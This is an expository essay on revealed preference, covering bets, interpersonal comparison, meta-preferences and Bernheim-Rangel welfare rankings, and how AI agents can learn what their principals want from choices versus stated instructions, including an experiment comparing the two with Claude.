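Sam eats a whole spoonful of wasabi, thinking it is avocado. An observer who didn't know about the mix-up would conclude that Sam loves wasabi. Beck (2024) borrows this example from the philosopher Johanna Thoma in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* to argue against the view that preferences are just patterns of choice. What people do depends on what they believe as well as what they want, so many combinations of beliefs and wants could explain the same act.

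Sam's mistake will become clear at the next meal. Beliefs about uncertain events are harder to separate from desires. Economists usually measure such beliefs by offering bets, but Baccelli (2015) explains in *Do bets reveal beliefs?* why bets mislead when the value of money depends on what happens. Robert Aumann sketched such a case in a letter to Leonard Savage, a fellow decision theorist. Mr. Smith's wife faces an operation that will either cure or kill her. Suppose Smith is a surgeon and she wants his opinion of her chances.

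Say Smith thinks a woman is as likely to live as to die, but a dollar would be worth only half as much to him if she died. A ticket that pays a dollar if she lives is worth 1/2 × 1 to him, and one that pays a dollar if she dies is worth 1/2 × 1/2. He values the first ticket twice as much, so an observer who assumes that a dollar is worth the same to him either way will infer that he gives her a two-thirds chance of living. All his other bets will be consistent with that figure. Bets reveal only the product of an outcome's probability and the value of money in that outcome, and no consistency test can separate the two.

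In one of Baccelli's variations, Smith's bets are at least inconsistent. If his wife died, Smith would become more cautious, and *x* dollars would be worth only √*x* to him. When the prize is 1 dollar, he is equally willing to bet on her survival or her death, which suggests a 50 percent chance of each. When the prize is 100 dollars, he values the bet on her survival ten times as much as the bet on her death, which suggests a 91 percent chance that she survives. The observer can tell from this inconsistency that the method has failed, but still can't tell what Smith believes.

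Baccelli argues that any complete solution requires preferences that go beyond choices, such as Smith's preferences about hypothetical situations. It is more direct to ask Smith how likely she is to survive, much as Yamin and colleagues asked language models how likely an illness was. Economists have preferred bets partly because a bet reveals a belief that someone is ready to act on.

### One room and two travelers

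Suppose an agent is booking for two colleagues and B has one room left. Whoever doesn't get it will stay at C. B is better than C by 3.6 points for the colleague with *w* = 0.7 and by only 0.4 for the one with *w* = 0.3. The larger gap doesn't show that the first colleague needs the room more, because multiplying all the second colleague's utilities by ten would raise their gap to 4 without changing their choices.

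Surcharges only replace points with dollars. If a point is worth 10 dollars to each of them, the first would pay 36 dollars for the room and the second 4. To conclude that the first cares more, we have to assume that a dollar matters equally to both, which is doubtful if one is much poorer. Economists have long disagreed about whether utility can be compared between people at all, as Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues note in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024).

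The agent could ask both colleagues to rate their disappointment from 0 to 10. That would help only if they used the scale the same way, but one person's 4 may be another's 8. An agent with a single principal can usually ignore the problem.

### Reasons, and options never offered

In another of Thoma's examples that Beck discusses, someone drinks coffee one day because she likes the taste. The next day she drinks tea because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. An agent could record that she prefers tea before meetings, but that record wouldn't be enough to decide whether to offer her decaffeinated coffee. Decaf might suit her better if she chose tea to stay calm, but it wouldn't if she chose tea because her guest drinks it.

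The agent could separate these reasons by varying the drinks and the guests, if it thought to. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Full-Stack Alignment* that choosing informative comparisons already requires some idea of what people value. To find out whether someone values integrity, for example, we have to know that a conflict between honesty and kindness would be a good test. The tea drinker could instead tell the agent her reason.

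Describing the options in more detail doesn't always help. Bernheim and Rangel (2008) observe in *Beyond Revealed Preference* that if we treated every feature of a decision as part of its options, each option would appear in only one decision. Past choices would then offer no guidance about new ones.

Economists usually predict choices among new options by fitting a formula to old choices and extending it. They can use the weights on quiet and nearness to rank any new hotel scored on both, but not to work out how much the traveler would pay for a hotel that accepts dogs if no hotel on the old lists did.

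Predicting choices from past behavior can fail even when a new menu contains only familiar options. In an example adapted from Bernheim and Rangel, someone picks sushi over pizza, pizza over curry, and curry over sushi. No utility function fits all three choices, so we can't use one to predict what this person would pick from a menu with all three meals. To find out, we would have to offer that menu or ask the person.

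### Preferences a person would disown

Some choices reveal a preference that the person would rather not have. A smoker may buy a pack every day, even at high prices, while wishing to lose the desire to smoke. An agent that varied the price would measure the desire accurately and keep the smoker supplied with cigarettes. Edelman and colleagues give the example of someone who puts a career before relationships. That person's choices look the same whether they come from ambition or social pressure.

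Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, proposed that people also have preferences about their preferences, or "rankings of preference rankings" (quoted in the blog post *Amartya Sen's commitments*, 2012). The smoker ranks smoking above not smoking, but would rather have the opposite ranking. Some choices, such as paying for a course to quit, are evidence of this higher ranking. But they conflict with the daily cigarette purchases, so the agent needs a reason to prioritize one kind of choice.

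The agent may also have created the preference. If it suggests pizza every Friday for two years, Ines may come to love pizza, and her orders will match the default because the default changed her taste. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that if alignment means satisfying expressed preferences, we can't distinguish a system that respects people's agency from one that shapes what they want. An experiment that randomly assigned people different suggestions for two years could show whether the suggestions changed their tastes, but not whether those people welcomed the change.

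### Are values more than preferences?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues trace many of these difficulties to the idea of preference itself. A preference only ranks options, while people construct their preferences from reasons and from values such as health, honesty and beauty. In their model, people first evaluate the options by each value separately, then weigh the values against one another where they can, and finally make a decision, which is the only step an observer of choices sees.

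Sometimes people can't weigh the values against each other. In one example, someone must choose between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. This person may find neither option better, yet not find them equally good. If the options were equally good, an extra 100 dollars on one side would decide the matter, and here it probably wouldn't. Assigning each option a single number can't represent this gap in the person's preferences. The person must still choose, and an observer who assumed the Luce rule would attribute the choice to near-indifference or noise.

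Sen makes a different objection, based on the distinction between sympathy and commitment. Someone who campaigns against torture partly to relieve the misery of hearing about it acts from sympathy, while someone who feels no worse off but campaigns because they think torture is wrong acts from commitment. Sen writes that a person with no use for the distinctions between their choices, interests and moral judgments "must be a bit of a fool," and he doubts that one ordering could describe all three.

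Someone who acts from commitment may still choose consistently, in which case Afriat's theorem guarantees that some utility function fits their purchases. Sen's argument shows that this function may not measure how well off the person is, but it doesn't show that the function is missing.

Alignment researchers often use preferences in place of values. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that 79 percent neither defined nor described values, while 82 percent used preferences as a stand-in. They drew their sample from papers that cite four well-known works, all closely tied to training on human feedback, so the review probably overstates how common this substitution is in the field as a whole.

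The main reply to the critics is that preferences are a useful summary for a limited task. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this for buying groceries and planning travel, where people usually know how to trade quality against cost or time against comfort. An agent that books hotels can serve the traveler well with a single weight *w* and no theory of why quiet matters. The criticism is much stronger against an agent meant to manage someone's affairs for years, because it will meet dilemmas and its principal's values will change.

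### Ranking options only where choices agree

Bernheim and Rangel propose respecting choices directly, without trying to determine what people really want. They would rank two options only when the choices between them never conflict.

Bernheim and Rangel separate what a person chooses from the *ancillary conditions* of the choice, such as its timing, the order of the list or a prominent default. An option *x* is *unambiguously chosen* over *y* if the person never chooses *y* when *x* is available, whatever else is on the menu and whatever the ancillary conditions.

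We can apply this proposal to the traveler who finds changing a reservation an effort. When the agent reserves B, this traveler moves to A only if the surcharge on B is more than 0.7 points. When the agent reserves A, they move to B only if the surcharge is less than 0.1. So B ranks above A at surcharges below 0.1, and A ranks above B at surcharges above 0.7. Between those figures, the traveler keeps whichever hotel the agent reserved, so the proposal leaves the two unranked. We could place the point of indifference at 0.4 earlier only by assuming that switching takes the same effort in both directions.

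They prove that the ranking is never circular, provided it is based on a choice from every possible finite menu. Suppose the person with circular tastes in food picks sushi when all three meals are available. Sushi then ranks above pizza, and pizza above curry. Sushi and curry remain unranked, because the person picked curry when only those two were available and sushi when all three were. Anything the person picks from a menu under some condition also counts as a best option on that menu, so the ranking never contradicts a choice. Every other ranking that never contradicts a choice leaves at least as many pairs of options unranked.

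More than one option can be best. In an example loosely based on an experiment, a shopper picks strawberry jam whenever it is one of two flavors, but buys nothing when there are thirty flavors. Strawberry jam and buying nothing then both count as best on the long menu. The shopper may have found the best jam when the choice was easy, or may sensibly have decided that choosing among thirty wasn't worth the trouble.

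The method withholds a ranking only when recorded choices conflict, so for a principal who accepts every default, the result depends on which defaults the agent has tried. If each option has been the default while all the others were available, the method ranks nothing. But if the agent has only ever reserved B, the record contains no choice of anything else, and B appears to be unambiguously chosen over every other hotel.

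Bernheim and Rangel argue that asking people to choose between their own conflicting choices only adds another choice, which can conflict with the others. Someone who plans on Monday to skip Friday's dessert and then orders it on Friday has made two conflicting choices. If we ask this person beforehand which one should count, they are again deciding in advance, and the dispute is about whether choices made in advance should override those made at the time.

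They would instead exclude choices made by people who misunderstood their options, and would accept evidence other than choices to identify those choices. American visitors to Britain sometimes step into traffic after looking the wrong way, and nobody concludes that they wanted to be hit. A person's report that they overlooked something can be enough reason to exclude a choice. So statements can help determine which choices to trust, even in a method designed to rely on choices.

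### An experiment with instructions and choices

In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, the economists Keaton Ellis and Wanying Huang used choices between lotteries to test whether it is better to watch principals or to let them explain what they want.

The researchers recruited adults in the United States for an online experiment in early 2026. Of the 296 who finished, they excluded six who wrote uninformative instructions and 23 who pasted text into their instructions, which left 267. Each person first chose between the lotteries in 13 pairs. Then, with those choices still on screen, they wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. Later they chose from 13 new pairs, without knowing that the researchers would use these choices to score the agents. Bonus payments gave them a reason to choose carefully and write useful instructions.

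Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 predicted each person's new choices twice, once from the 13 earlier choices and once from the written instructions.

| Information about the person | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Two choices from easy pairs | 68% |
| Written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

The 3-point advantage of choices over instructions is statistically clear but small. It looks larger when compared with the model's default in the first row, because instructions removed about 17 percent of the default's errors and choices removed about 26 percent.

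Two choices were enough to equal the instructions only if they came from the harder pairs or from pairs designed to reveal departures from standard theory. In the easy pairs, one lottery was clearly better or had a much higher average payout, so most people probably chose alike. Such choices reveal little about an individual, for the same reason that booking B reveals little.

People's difficulty in writing seems to explain most of the gap. When Claude described a person's preferences after seeing the same 13 choices, its description worked about as well as the choices. Claude's descriptions were also much longer than people's own, averaging 1,546 characters against 239. The result shows that text can convey the information, but not that people could have put it into words, since Claude worked from their choices rather than their thoughts.

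Predictions from people's choices had the greatest advantage over predictions from their instructions for those who departed most from expected utility theory. Someone might prefer a sure prize to a four-in-five chance of a larger one, but prefer a one-in-five chance of the larger prize to a one-in-four chance of the smaller. The second pair is the first with every chance of winning divided by four, so expected utility theory implies the same preference in both. Each such departure lowered the accuracy of predictions from instructions by 4.1 percentage points and of predictions from choices by 2.6. For people with no such departures, the two methods were about equally accurate.

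Choices predicted better than instructions for 46 percent of people, instructions predicted better for 28 percent, and the two tied for the other 27 percent (the figures are rounded). With 13 questions, one lucky prediction moves a score by almost 8 points, so chance must have decided some of the results, and we shouldn't treat these groups as fixed types of people.

The participants also had to pick one of the two agents to act for them. Leaving out ties, 56 percent picked the one that turned out to be more accurate, which is not significantly better than guessing. Luck in the scores made the more accurate agent harder to predict, but people also had mistaken beliefs. Those who picked the agent given their instructions expected it to do better, but on average it did worse. Those who picked the agent given their choices correctly expected it to do better but greatly overestimated the difference.

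The scoring favors choices over statements in one respect, because the researchers judged both agents by what people chose later. If someone wrote "always take the higher average" and then chose otherwise in both rounds, the agent that followed the instructions lost points, even if the person would have called those choices mistakes. The result is therefore good evidence about which method predicts choices, but weaker evidence about which method serves people better.

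### What a statement can settle under overlap

Statements are most useful when the principal's choices match the default. Suppose again that the traveler's *w* is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7. The agent can ask, "If B were full, would you rather have A or C?" instead of hiding B, which would lose the traveler 0.4 points. If travelers answer such questions correctly 90 percent of the time, the average loss when B sells out falls from 1.6 points to 0.32.

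The traveler can also say, "I didn't look at the others," which would stop the agent from inferring anything about *w*. A principal who approves a draft can say whether it was good or whether they were in a hurry.

A statement from Lena can supply the number that we can't infer from her record of replacing laptops. Suppose the price is the only cost of a replacement, and she says that having a new laptop for a year is worth 90 percent of that price. We know from her behavior that the cost is 1.39 + 0.9*c*, so *c* must be 6.6. Her answer has to be accurate, because if she had said 100 percent, *c* would be 13.9, more than twice as much.

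### When statements are ambiguous too

An agent needs assumptions to interpret speech, just as it does to interpret choices. A traveler whose decision rule is to do the opposite of what they want might also say the opposite of what they mean. Even if we assume people are sincere, different preferences can produce the same words.

Ellis and Huang imagine a traveler who asks an agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets one with an extremely long layover. Someone who would pay 10 dollars to avoid each hour of waiting and someone who would pay 100 might both have given that instruction. The agent could find out which kind of traveler it has by offering a choice between two flights, one of which costs 80 dollars more and takes five hours less.

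Values written as general principles are harder to interpret. Edelman and colleagues consider an AI instructed to be helpful. A student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. It could help the student pass by giving the answers, help them learn by refusing, or explain the ideas without solving the problems. Edelman and colleagues argue that follow-up questions only postpone the difficulty, because the AI still has no standard for an adequate answer. That seems too pessimistic for narrow tasks. An agent doesn't need a theory of value to ask which of two flights someone would take, but one might help it decide what being helpful to a student means.

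What people say can also match the agent's default. Edelman and colleagues warn that after a long conversation with an AI, it is hard to tell the preferences people would have reported on their own from suggestions they accepted. Suppose the agent asks, "I assume quiet matters more to you?" If 95 percent of travelers with *w* = 0.7 say yes, but so do 60 percent of those with *w* = 0.3, a yes raises the probability that *w* = 0.7 only from 50 to 61 percent. A no would lower it to 11 percent. As with default options, disagreement is much stronger evidence than agreement. An agent that asks neutral questions, or randomly varies which answer it suggests, will learn more from a yes.

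When statements and choices conflict, the agent has to decide which to follow. Ellis and Huang gave models a person's instructions and earlier choices in cases where the two led to different predictions. Claude followed the instructions 67 percent of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 followed them 49 percent of the time. Ellis and Huang suggest that the companies' training methods may explain the difference. If the same tendencies carried over to shopping, Claude would be more likely than GPT-5.4 to comply when a smoker wrote "don't buy me cigarettes" after months of buying them.
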